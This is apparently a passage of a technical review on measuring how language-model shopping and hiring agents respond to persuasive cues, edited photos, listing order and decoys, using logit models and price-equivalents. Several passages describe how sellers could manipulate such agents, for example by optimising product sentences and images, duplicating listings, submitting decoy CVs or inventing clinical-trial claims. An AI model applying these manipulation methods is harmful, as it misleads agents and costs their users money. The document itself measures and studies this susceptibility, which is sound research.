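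The spread of the weights, τ, can matter more than their average, μ, because sellers can choose which sentence to use. If μ is 0.8 and τ is 0.5, an average sentence raises a lamp's chance of selection from 10% to 20%. The best of 50 sentences would typically have a weight of about 1.9 and raise that chance to 43%. A seller could find such a sentence by having a language model write variants and then testing them, much as GPT-4.1 rewrote titles in ACES.

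Both μ and τ describe only the population the sentences came from. Ten scarcity notices written by one researcher may share a tone or length that real sellers' notices don't have, and the model would attribute the effect of that shared style to scarcity. A sample from real shops would be more representative. Including neutral sentences and a length score would help separate the family's effect from the effect of adding any text.

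### Edited photographs

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) studied how far a better picture can change an agent's choice. The team collected 100 images for each of four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, hiring a job candidate (using synthetic pictures) and booking a hotel. To make a simple edit of each picture, they told an image-editing model to make it more appealing while keeping the item the same. They also made an optimised version over many rounds, in which a language model compared versions of the picture and gave feedback to guide the next edit.

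Nine vision-language models then chose between pairs of images showing different items, such as two hotel lobbies. Simple edits raised an image's probability of being chosen by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 over the original. Two of the three optimisation methods often added another 0.1 to 0.3. The table gives the results for one of these methods, averaged over the four tasks. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons an image won against the other two versions, so 50% would mean the editing made no difference.

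| Chooser | Original | Simple edit | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22 | 57 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 57 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27 | 53 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27 | 53 | 71 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28 | 56 | 70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29 | 54 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 56 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 54 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 | 57 | 67 |
| People | 29 | 59 | 66 |

The figures for people come from 64 of the 154 participants in the human experiments. People responded to the edits about as much as the models did. The models' figures may be slightly inflated, because the team showed each pair in both orders and dropped the choices that changed with the order, which were probably those between the most evenly matched options. So the comparison with original images gives little reason to think that pictures sway agents more than they sway people.

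A further test compared the optimised images from the three methods with each other and found a difference between models and people. Qwen3-VL chose one method's images in 77% of comparisons and another's in 13%, while GPT-5.2 chose them in 67% and 21%. The 50 people in this test chose the same two methods' images 52% and 51% of the time. The sample was too small to detect slight preferences, but large enough to detect a gap the size of the models'. Some optimised images must therefore have features that attract these models much more than they attract people. The optimisation used only Gemini 3 Flash as its judge, yet the other eight models also strongly preferred the same methods' images over the weakest method's.

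### What fitting the logit would add

Cherep and colleagues describe the models' choices with a two-option logit in which each image has a latent visual utility. They use the logit to explain the method but never estimate the utilities. They analyze the choices with linear probability models, which give valid average effects for the pairs they tested.

A logit model could include a constant for each hotel and weights for the simple edit, the optimised edit and the image's place in the pair. With the position weight, the analyst could keep the trials in which the order decided the choice. Comparing an edit's weight with the differences between the hotel constants would show how much better a rival hotel would need to be to be chosen over one with an edited picture.

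If all items are equally attractive, utilities of about 1.0 for the simple edit and 1.5 for the optimised one, relative to the original, reproduce Qwen3-VL's row in the table to within about two points. The same rough method gives utilities of about 0.7 and 0.9 for GPT-5.2, and about 0.8 and 1.0 for people. The logit can also use these utilities to predict choices among more than two options. On a page of eight equally good hotels, an optimised picture would raise a hotel's share of Qwen3-VL's choices from 12.5% to about 39%. That prediction needs testing, because an agent may compare eight pictures differently from two.

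Neither kind of analysis can show what an edit is worth in stars or dollars, because the experiments did not vary ratings or prices alongside the pictures.

### Edits that change the offer

These effects count as a susceptibility only if the edits leave the item unchanged. Cherep and colleagues checked this by asking people to match each original with its optimised version. Both raters got the match wrong for only 11 of 400 pairs, 10 of them pictures of job candidates. But this test can miss changes to the item, because people can still recognise a hotel room after an edit adds a fireplace.

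The team also had a language model describe the changes, used embeddings to group the descriptions, and summarised each group as a theme. Some themes affect only presentation, such as warmer light in hotel rooms and evening skies over houses. Others change what is being offered, such as houses gaining pools, patios and outdoor kitchens and losing nearby power lines, or hotels gaining marble tables and skyline views. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some of these additions could rationally make an item more attractive.

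If the pool is real, preferring that house may serve the user well. If it isn't, the picture is a false claim, like the earlier hotel photograph showing a desk that the room lacks. Either way, the agent's choice doesn't show a weakness for attractive photography. Each optimised image combines many changes, so the published effects don't show how much came from lighting and how much from pools.

An experimenter could vary the photo edits separately to measure the effect of each, with one indicator for evening light and another for the pool. Some listings could also state in the text that the house has no pool. If the pool in the photo had just as much weight in the agent's choices for those listings, the agent would be responding to a pool it had reason to know didn't exist.

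The team also tested whether the themes generalise by giving them to the image editor as instructions for 20 new images in each task. The resulting images beat the simple edits in three of the four tasks, all except products. For products, the team used separate themes for each category, and the new images won 59% of comparisons, against 56% for simple edits, a difference that could be due to chance. Themes that attract an agent to one kind of product, such as backpacks, may not work for another, such as beds.

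### Evening out the pictures

As a defence, Cherep and colleagues had an image model even out the irrelevant visual differences between two pictures before the agent chose. One round weakened the agents' preference for the optimised images somewhat, and three rounds weakened it further but did not eliminate it. The edits had a similar effect on the choices of 40 people. For hotels, they chose the optimised picture 72% of the time before the edits and 57% after three rounds.

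The method makes the pictures more alike partly by giving the unedited one some of the other's features, so the agent may be comparing two hotels that don't look like either picture. Its choices also changed more often when the team swapped the order of the images, so a seller who can no longer win with a better photograph may still gain from being listed first.

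## Pricing an influence: trade-offs with money

The price-equivalent of a cue or a position is the price premium that offsets its effect on the agent's choice. If an agent is as likely to buy a $33 lamp with a badge as an otherwise identical $30 lamp without one, the badge has a price-equivalent of $3, or 10%. Economists use the same calculation to estimate people's willingness to pay for an attribute, such as a sea view. Money is a natural unit for measuring manipulation because the premium is how much more a seller could charge by adding the cue, and the user would pay it and get nothing in return.

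### Why the scale cancels

Suppose that an agent's utility for a lamp falls by α for each dollar of price and rises by b if the lamp has a badge, and that the agent's scale, μ, multiplies both. An experimenter takes two identical lamps, puts the badge on one of them and raises its price by D dollars. The log-odds that the agent buys this lamp are

μ·(b − α·D)

The lamps tie when this expression is zero. Because μ multiplies the whole expression, it has no effect on where the tie falls:

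D = b/α

If price enters as a logarithm with weight −γ, the scale cancels in the same way. The tie falls where the logarithm of the price ratio equals b/γ, so the premium is

exp(b/γ) − 1

This is the formula behind the 92% premium for Claude Sonnet 4's "Overall Pick" badge.

With the linear form, an influence is worth a fixed number of dollars, and with the logarithmic form, it is worth a fixed percentage of the price. If a badge has a weight of 0.6 and price has a weight of −0.05 per dollar, the badge is worth $12 on any lamp. If log price has a weight of −1.5 instead, the badge is worth 49% of the price, which is about $15 on a $30 lamp and $148 on a $300 one. Neither form is a safe default. *PriceBench* tested 28 language models on hotel bookings, and 21 of them clearly preferred lower prices. The linear form fitted better for ten of these and the logarithmic form for another ten, with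 one tie.

### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose hotel rooms for a user. They took the room features from a 2015 study by Masiero, Heo and Pan, who estimated what people would pay for rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The features combine into 480 possible rooms, priced from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, which the team paired at random into 240 dilemmas. Each model answered every dilemma at temperature 0, then again with the two rooms swapped. The team fitted a multinomial logit to each set of answers and divided each feature's weight by the price weight.

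Comparing the models by their raw weights would have been misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro had by far the largest weight on access to the hotel's club, 9.9 on a standardised scale, compared with 3.7 for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama 3.3 70B. But its price weight was even larger (−13.3, against −3.1 and −1.2), so its willingness to pay for the club was the lowest. The table gives willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars, averaged over the two orders.

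| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 18 | 7 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |

All three models would pay more than people for the club and for free cancellation, and less for the view. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a reference, which is sensible, because an agent's user may want different things from guests at one hotel in 2015. Some estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so Llama's figure for the club depends on assuming that utility stays linear beyond that difference.

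Wording had a large effect on these values. The prompt mentioned that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Cutting that description reduced willingness to pay for the club by about half in all three models. Adding praise of the harbour view, with famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, nearly doubled willingness to pay for the view for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two. For GPT-4o, the increase was more than HK$700 a night. Breakfast is useful information about the club, but it is hard to see why a typical user would pay that much more for a view because it includes famous people's boats.

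Information about the user changed the values even more. Three past choices of the more expensive room multiplied willingness to pay for the club by between 6 and 10. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini 3.1 Pro's willingness to pay for the club reached HK$92,562 a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The model had almost stopped responding to price, as it arguably should for such a traveller, and dividing by a price weight close to zero gives a very large number even if the club isn't that attractive. Adding three past choices of the more expensive room to this persona made the price weight positive, so the ratio no longer had a sensible meaning.

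A budget-conscious student caused the opposite problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro always took the cheaper room, so its weights had no finite estimates. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B took it in over 95% of dilemmas, and their estimates imply that they would pay to avoid a harbour view.

Reusens and colleagues also tried Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a Haiku model, but left them out of the main results. These models' choices fit the logit poorly, strongly favored the first room, or gave price a positive weight. *PriceBench* similarly excluded five models that took the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. Willingness to pay is therefore hardest to estimate for some of the agents that a seller could most easily exploit.

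*PriceBench* estimated the dollar value of one extra point on a ten-point review score, at a room price of $250, for the 20 models with well-identified weights. The values ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. The highest comparable estimate for people was about $61. The value also varied within one model family, from $107 for GPT-5.4 to $222 for the Mini version and $500 for Nano.

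These dollar values are rates for small improvements, calculated as the ratio of the two weights times $250. The exact formula gives a value for a whole point of $133 for GPT-5.4 and nearly $18,000 for Phi-4 Mini, although no room in the test cost more than $1,650. The values also depend on the prompt. Phi-4 Mini's rate fell from $1,020 to $147 when it had to reason before answering. The ranking of the six models tested this way was more stable.

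### Raising the price until the cue stops winning

Buecheler and colleagues measured price-equivalents directly instead of dividing one estimated weight by another. They used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, and the two products in each pair had the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications. The team then added a cue to one product and raised its price above its rival's by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 or 26%. At each premium, the agent chose 24 times from each pair, and the cue appeared equally often on each product and in each position. Testing one cue in one category therefore took 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials. The main audit ran 113,472 trials with seven models between July and September 2026.

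Let S(g) be the share of trials in which the agent chooses the product with the cue when that product costs a fraction g more than its rival. S(g) is an average over the product pairs, both positions and both assignments of the cue. The price-equivalent is

PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

or, in words, the smallest premium at which the agent no longer chooses the product with the cue more than half the time. The team found this point by drawing straight lines between the measured shares, so they did not need to assume a logit. The result still depends on the products, the prompt, the temperature and the fact that each product is first half the time.

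The table gives the main results for GPT-4o. The selection rates are for headphones.

| Sentence added | Selection rate at equal prices | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular choice | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Number 1 best seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
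| Recommended by experts | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Only a few left | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 9 in 10 keep it (rival: 1 in 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% | Over 26% |

GPT-4o chose the headphones with the cue at least 95% of the time in six of the conditions, including one that tested the 10,000-customer claim against a neutral sentence of similar length. The price-equivalents of these six cues ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, even though their selection rates were almost the same. A price difference of about 2% was enough to offset the effect of the sentence about a serial number.

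Win rates at equal prices and price-equivalents can also rank cues in opposite orders. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the scarcity notice 95% of the time and the one with the "9 in 10 keep it" wording 72% of the time, but the price-equivalents were 1.6% and 22.3%. In a logit with one fixed price weight, the cue with the higher win rate at equal prices would also have the higher price-equivalent, so GPT-4o's choices must have responded less to price when the descriptions mentioned keeping and returning. The comparison is imperfect because both products had an added sentence in the "9 in 10 keep it" condition.

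The price-equivalent is the more useful guide for a seller. The team scored nine cues on each of five pairs of headphones, picked the best for each pair and tested it again in fresh trials. The chosen cues, all expert recommendations, had price-equivalents 13.3 percentage points above the average of the nine. In a separate test, the team combined a customer-count claim, a store associate's recommendation and a scarcity notice in one description and detected no interaction, so their effects may roughly add up. However, with only six pairs of products, the test could have missed a moderate interaction.

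Buecheler and colleagues trust the rankings and rough sizes of these estimates, but not the exact percentages. The price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim was 10% for one pair of headphones and over 26% for another. Rephrasing the question moved some estimates by up to 8 points, and under one phrasing the 10,000-customer claim overtook the "9 in 10 keep it" wording.

The figures may also apply only to nearly identical products. Without any cue, GPT-4o chose the more expensive of two identical products in only 2% of trials when their prices differed by 2%. The estimated price weights on the varied ACES pages were much smaller than that would imply, which may partly explain why the "Overall Pick" badge was worth 65% to 138% there. The cues and most of the models were also different.

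### When the price range is too narrow

GPT-4o still preferred the coffee machine that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" at the highest premium tested, so the experiment shows only that the price-equivalent exceeds 26%. Statisticians call such a result censored. An analyst should report it as a lower bound, because ranking it as 26% could put it below weaker cues.

Censoring also happens at the bottom of the range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with the scarcity notice in only 19% of trials at equal prices. Raising that product's price could only make it less attractive, so the experiment can't measure the notice's negative effect as a price difference. To measure that, the team would have had to lower the price until the agent chose the product half the time.

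Averaging can also hide large differences between products and positions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the claim of 10,000 customers, the overall price-equivalent was 1.8%, but the median of the six pairs was 10.0%. In some pairs, the product with the claim lost most of its sales at a small premium, which pulled the average share below half even though the model still usually chose that product in other pairs. For GPT-4o, the scarcity notice was worth 6.1% on the first product and 0.9% on the second, but the combined figure was 1.6%, below the 3.5% midpoint. The combined figure describes an average over this mix of products and positions, so a seller with one product in a fixed position could do much better or worse.

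### The price of being first

The same method can put a price on being listed first. The team showed each model two identical products without cues and raised the price of the first until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, every model chose the first product practically every time, so selection rates alone would make them all look completely dependent on order. But the price increase needed to offset this preference was only 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. It was 14% for GPT-4o mini and at least 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B. The first four models therefore mostly used position as a tiebreaker, but whoever controls the order could get the last two to choose a product at a much higher price.

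Position also prevented the team from putting a price on a better photograph. They made a more attractive version of each product photograph by editing the scene around the product, and showed a vision model both listings in one screenshot. At equal prices, the model chose the first listing in every trial. The better photograph came first in half the trials, so it won exactly half, and the definition above would give it a price-equivalent of zero. That would be wrong, because the choices contain no information about the photograph. When the model saw the images one at a time, it rated the edited ones as slightly more premium. It also responded somewhat to price, but still chose the first listing in 78% of trials when the price gap was 30%. Buecheler and colleagues suggest having the model value one product at a time, or choose between the images alone.

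### Matching a cue to a discount

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) priced cues without making any cue compete with a price difference. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash chose between a skincare product from a well-known brand and one from an invented brand. When the products had the same specifications, the models rarely chose the invented brand. A 10% discount raised its win rate to 67%, and a 20% discount to 79%.

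In a second experiment, the researchers kept the specifications identical and changed only the invented brand's description. When the description claimed that dermatologists had helped develop the product and that a clinical trial had proved its efficacy, the product's win rate was 73%. Interpolating between the win rates for the two discounts makes the claim equivalent to a 15.3% discount. By the same method, it was worth an extra 0.17 stars or 1.92 times as many reviews. Social proof was worth a 7.4% discount and scarcity only 1.3%. The researchers had invented the clinical trial, so the figures show how much a false claim could be worth to a seller.

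This method depends on the shape of the discount curve, which is nearly flat at the top. The largest discount gave the invented brand a win rate of only 82%. The 95% interval for the clinical claim's win rate runs from 59% to 87%. The lower end corresponds to a discount of about 9%, but no discount in the experiment produced a win rate as high as the upper end.

Pooling the models makes the figure of 0.17 stars harder to interpret. The clinical claim won 55% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69% with GPT-4o mini and 99% with Gemini 3 Flash. With Claude, the invented product's win rate levelled off at 42.5% as its rating improved, so no rating advantage in the experiment matched the claim, and the pooled figure doesn't apply to Claude.

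If utility is a sum with fixed weights, Chu and Hou's method and the price sweep should agree after converting units. For example, with a logarithmic price term, a cue worth a 15.3% discount would support an 18% premium. But the methods can disagree if a cue also changes how strongly the agent responds to price, as the "9 in 10 keep it" wording seems to have done for GPT-4o. The sweep captures that change because the cue and the price difference appear in the same trial. Chu and Hou's method, however, can express a cue in discounts, stars and reviews using one set of win rates.

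### Agents that ignore price

Under a logit model, a cue's price-equivalent is its effect on utility divided by the agent's price sensitivity. It can therefore be large either because the cue is strong or because the agent barely responds to price, which is the main problem with using price-equivalents to compare agents.

The table gives price-equivalents for headphones. The second column shows the control without cues, in which one of two identical products cost 10% more. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, outputs a probability for each option instead of text.

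| Model | Chose the more expensive of two identical products | Only a few left | Best seller, over 10,000 customers | Recommended by experts | 9 in 10 keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 1.7% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 0 or less | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
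| Nova Micro | 44% | 1.2% | Over 110% | 1.9% | Over 110% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.0% | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Nova Micro kept choosing the best seller even when it cost more than twice as much as its rival, while GPT-4o stopped at a premium of 12.9%. But at equal prices, both models chose the best seller every time, so there is no sign that the best-seller claim influenced Nova Micro more. The difference may come entirely from how the models respond to price, since Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time whether it cost 10% or 80% more.

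Price sensitivity explains only some of the differences in the table. GPT-4o and Jev avoided the more expensive of two identical products about equally well, but an expert recommendation was worth 19.8% to GPT-4o and 1.5% to Jev. The same recommendation was worth 1.9% to Nova Micro, which is surprisingly low for an agent that ignores price, although the 95% interval reaches 26%.

One remedy is to report pull and price sensitivity separately, which is why Buecheler and colleagues recommend always running the control. Suppose agent C has a weight of 0.5 on a badge and −0.5 on log price, while agent D has 2 and −4. The badge is worth a 172% premium to C and 65% to D, so C looks far more susceptible. But when two lamps are otherwise tied, adding the badge to one raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to 62% for C and to 88% for D. A reader who sees both weights can tell that C's large premium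 comes from its weak response to price. The two weights still don't give a single ranking of agents, and each weight on its own depends on the agent's scale.

An influence can also be measured in star ratings. In the experiments by Allouah and colleagues, the "Overall Pick" badge was worth most to Gemini 2.5 Flash and least to GPT-4.1, whether in stars or in money. The two measures won't always agree, because agents differ in how they trade quality against price. At the *PriceBench* rates, a cue worth a fifth of a review point would be worth about $21 to GPT-5.4 and $100 to GPT-5.4 Nano. Ratings are the better measure for a traveller whose employer pays, but an agent that ignores ratings would look extremely susceptible on that scale too.

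### The user's expected loss

A third approach is to estimate how much worse off the cue makes the user. Suppose that a seller puts a cue on the worse of two products. Let p be the probability that the agent buys the worse product without the cue, and p′ the probability with it. The expected loss that the cue causes is

loss = utility gap × (p′ − p)

Claude Sonnet 4's 2025 weights from ACES are 1.06 for the badge and −1.623 for log price. If the lamp with the badge had a utility 0.5 below its rival's, that would be equivalent to costing 36% more than an identical lamp. The badge would raise the probability that the agent buys the worse lamp from 37.8% to 63.7%, so the expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.259, or about 0.13 units of utility. Dividing by 1.623 and converting from logarithms gives a loss equivalent to about 8% of the price.

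This calculation assumes that the agent's utility without the badge is also the user's. In other words, the agent weighs price and quality as the user would, the badge carries no information, and the random term reflects nothing that the user cares about. If the random term instead stands for real qualities that the analyst didn't record, the loss is

loss = ln Σ exp(V) − [ln Σ exp(V + b·c) − b·p′]

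where V is utility without the badge, b is the badge's weight, and c is 1 for the lamp with the badge and 0 for the other. The first term is the user's expected utility when the agent chooses without the badge. The bracket is the expected utility with the badge, after subtracting the badge's own contribution, which is worth nothing to the user. The result is about 9% of the price, so in this example the interpretation of the random term hardly matters.

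The assumption that the agent and the user weigh price and quality alike matters more. In their paper on consumer theory, Reusens and colleagues point out that agents don't observe users' true preferences and must infer them from prompts, past behaviour and demographic information. An analyst who takes the agent's weights as the user's will miss any mistake in that inference.

The loss also depends on how much worse the product is. The table repeats the first calculation for other gaps.

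| Utility gap | Buys the worse lamp, no badge | Buys the worse lamp, badge | Loss caused by the badge, as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 74% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 64% | 8% |
| 1 | 27% | 51% | 16% |
| 2 | 12% | 28% | 22% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The loss is greatest at moderate gaps, where the badge still changes many choices and each of them costs the user something.

Expected loss can separate a response to the badge from a failure to respond to price, provided the analyst calculates it from the user's preferences instead of the agent's. Suppose two lamps differ only in that one has the badge and costs $10 more, and the user wants the cheaper one. Two agents both have a weight of 1.06 on the badge. One has a price weight of −0.05 per dollar, so the badge is equivalent to a price cut of about $21. The other ignores price, so no premium offsets the badge. Without the badge,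 the first agent overpays by an average of $3.78 and the second by $5. The badge raises the average overpayment by $2.59 for the first agent and $2.43 for the second, so it causes about the same harm in both cases.

That changes if the seller can raise the price. When the lamp with the badge costs $100 more than the other lamp, the badge adds about $24 to the second agent's average overpayment but only $1.24 to the first agent's, because the first agent almost never buys the badged lamp at that price.

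## When the logit model misdescribes the agent

The conditional logit predicts that the odds of an agent choosing one lamp over another stay the same whatever else the shop lists beside them. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and transport economists have a standard counterexample. Half of a town's commuters drive to work and half take a blue bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses red. Presumably half of the commuters still drive, and a quarter take each colour of bus. But the logit keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at one to one and gives the red bus the same odds, so it predicts a third of commuters for each option. This means it predicts that a third of the drivers would switch to the bus because some buses were repainted.

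The red bus/blue bus problem is common in online shops, where the same phone cover may appear under several brand names. Suppose an agent finds two lamps equally good, and the seller of lamp B lists it seven times under slightly different titles. Under the logit model, lamp A's share falls from 50% to 12.5%. If the agent recognises the copies as one product, lamp A keeps its 50% and each copy gets about 7%. An agent that satisfied IIA perfectly would reward sellers for listing the same product many times, so IIA is not a desirable property in an agent.

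In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a version of this test on Jev, the model that outputs a probability for each option. Jev had to pick the right label for a short text, such as a message to a bank. They first offered it the right label and the most tempting wrong one, then added a paraphrase of the wrong one. On texts where both labels were in contention, adding the paraphrase lowered the right label's average probability from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas the logit model predicts a fall to about 49%. Nearly all of the paraphrase's 12.4% came from the wrong label it resembled. Kev-4B, a small model that scores each option separately, came much closer to the logit prediction. If these results carry over from labels to products, a seller would gain little from flooding the page when the agent is Jev, but a lot when it is Kev-4B.

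A nested logit can represent this. The analyst groups similar options into nests, and each nest competes with the others through a combined utility:

V(nest) = λ · ln Σ exp(V(k)/λ)

The sum runs over the options in the nest. When λ is 1, the model is an ordinary logit, and as λ approaches 0, extra copies add nothing to the nest's share. Jev's averages imply a λ of roughly 0.2. The analyst must group the products before fitting the model, and IIA still holds within each nest. A mixed logit can allow the random terms of similar options to be correlated, but estimating it requires simulation and more data.

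### Adding a worse option

An experimenter can test IIA by offering an agent two options, adding a third that is clearly worse than both, and checking whether the odds of choosing the first over the second change. Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published a test in 1984 that works on existing data. The analyst estimates the weights from the full choice sets, then again using only the trials in which the agent chose one of a smaller set of options. Under IIA, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance.

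Within a single prompt, softmax satisfies IIA exactly. But adding an option changes the prompt, so the language model also computes new scores for the old options.

Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two. If D is the resulting change in the log-odds between those two, their index is

I = 2 / [1 + exp(|D|)]

which equals 1 when the odds don't move. The table converts each model's average index back into log-odds, then divides by the model's scale κ to express the shift in percentage points of expected return. Both conversions give lower bounds on the average shift.

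| Model | IIA index | Shift in log-odds | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.498 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.503 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
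| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.2 | 4.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best index and Gemma 4 31B the worst, but this is largely a difference in scale. In units of return, the worse portfolio shifted Llama's preferences more than twice as much as Gemma's. Buchanan and Foster also observe that models with a strong position bias tend to score badly on IIA, and suggest that the same sensitivity causes both. Scale could also explain part of this pattern, because a larger κ lowers both indices.

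The figures for some of the proprietary models are probably too pessimistic, because the researchers estimated probabilities from repeated answers, and sampling noise alone would make the odds appear to move. Rajput and colleagues avoided this by running every option set twice and subtracting the noise. They still found that every type of added option shifted the odds. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically moved the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.23 in the two main datasets, enough to turn 50% into about 55%. The shift grew with the length of the list and reached about 1 in log-odds with 255 options. A single added option rarely changed the decision, though. For the banking messages, Jev's top choice changed 5–6% of the time, or 15% if the new option was a paraphrase.

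### Decoys

A decoy is an option that is worse than one rival, the target, in every respect, but worse than another, the competitor, in only some. In the attraction effect, which marketing researchers documented in people in 1982, adding a decoy makes the target more popular. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters for six occupations. In one prompt for a nursing job, the target has 3 years' experience in clinical decisions and 6 in patient care, and the competitor has 6 and 3. The decoy has 2 and 5, so the target beats it on both counts and the competitor beats it on only one.

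The decoy raised the target's chance of being hired in every occupation for GPT-3.5 and in five of the six for GPT-4. In the sixth, mechanical engineering, the effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. Candidates who were worse than both others had little influence. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit it by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name.

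Other experiments provide similar evidence. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) had already tested language models with decoys in product choices. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) found the attraction effect in several GPT models, but also the repulsion effect, in which a decoy makes its target less popular. In Jev, a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, the opposite of attraction. A seller therefore can't assume that a decoy will help.

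The size of the decoy effect in shopping is unclear. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) describes decoy effects in language models as consistent with shifts of 20–30% in people, but cites other work for this instead of measuring it. Devine and colleagues (2025) studied 3.6 million wine purchases from UK grocery shops and found that decoys changed people's preferences by only about 1%.

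Nested and mixed logits can't reproduce the attraction effect. As *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) explains, every random utility model satisfies regularity, meaning that adding an option to the choice set can never make an existing option more likely to be chosen. A decoy that makes its target more likely to be chosen violates regularity, so the analyst needs a model in which an option's utility depends on the other options in the set.

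Tomlinson and Benson (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let the weights depend on the average features of the choice set:

V(j) = [β + A·x̄]·x(j)

Here x̄ is the list of average features and A is a table showing how much each average changes each weight. With ten features, A has 100 entries, which can hardly be estimated from an experiment that always shows the same products. Affonso uses a much simpler version, which adds a fixed bonus to whichever product has a decoy. But the analyst then has to specify in advance which product a decoy favours, and is assuming the effect instead of explaining it.

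The agent may instead compare ranks. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a rule based on ranks can produce the attraction effect. In a simple version, a candidate gets one point for each rival they beat on each qualification. The target and the competitor for the nursing job start with one point each. Adding the decoy gives the target two more points and the competitor one more, so the target leads 3–2.

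### Cues that change the response to price

A plain logit gives price the same weight on every page. Buecheler and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each condition of their headphone experiment and found very different slopes for GPT-4o. Without cues, the log-odds of choosing the more expensive product fell by about 1.1 for each percentage point of extra price. They fell by only 0.3 when that product's page claimed 10,000 customers, and by 0.1 when it said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it".

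Using the wrong slope can badly distort a price-equivalent. The claim of 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, which at a slope of 0.3 implies a pull of about 3.9. Dividing that pull by the slope without cues would give a price-equivalent of only 3.5%. The usual remedy is an interaction term:

V = b·c − (α − δ·c)·g

Here g is the product's extra price, c is 1 if it has the cue, and δ is how much the cue weakens the response to price. The cue's price-equivalent becomes b/(α − δ).

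Part of the change in slope may come from averaging over products. Without cues, the two products in every pair are equally good, so all the curves cross 50% near a premium of zero. With the claim of 10,000 customers, they crossed at premiums ranging from 10% to over 26%. Averaging steep curves that fall at different prices produces a gentler curve. By a rough calculation, if the crossing points had a standard deviation of six percentage points, a slope of 1.1 in every pair would look like a slope of about 0.3 in the pooled data. Estimating a separate cue weight for each pair would show how much of the change in slope is real.

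For GPT-4o's four strongest cues, Buecheler and colleagues also let the price slope depend on the product's position. They could not distinguish this interaction from zero, and including it changed the price-equivalents by at most about one point.

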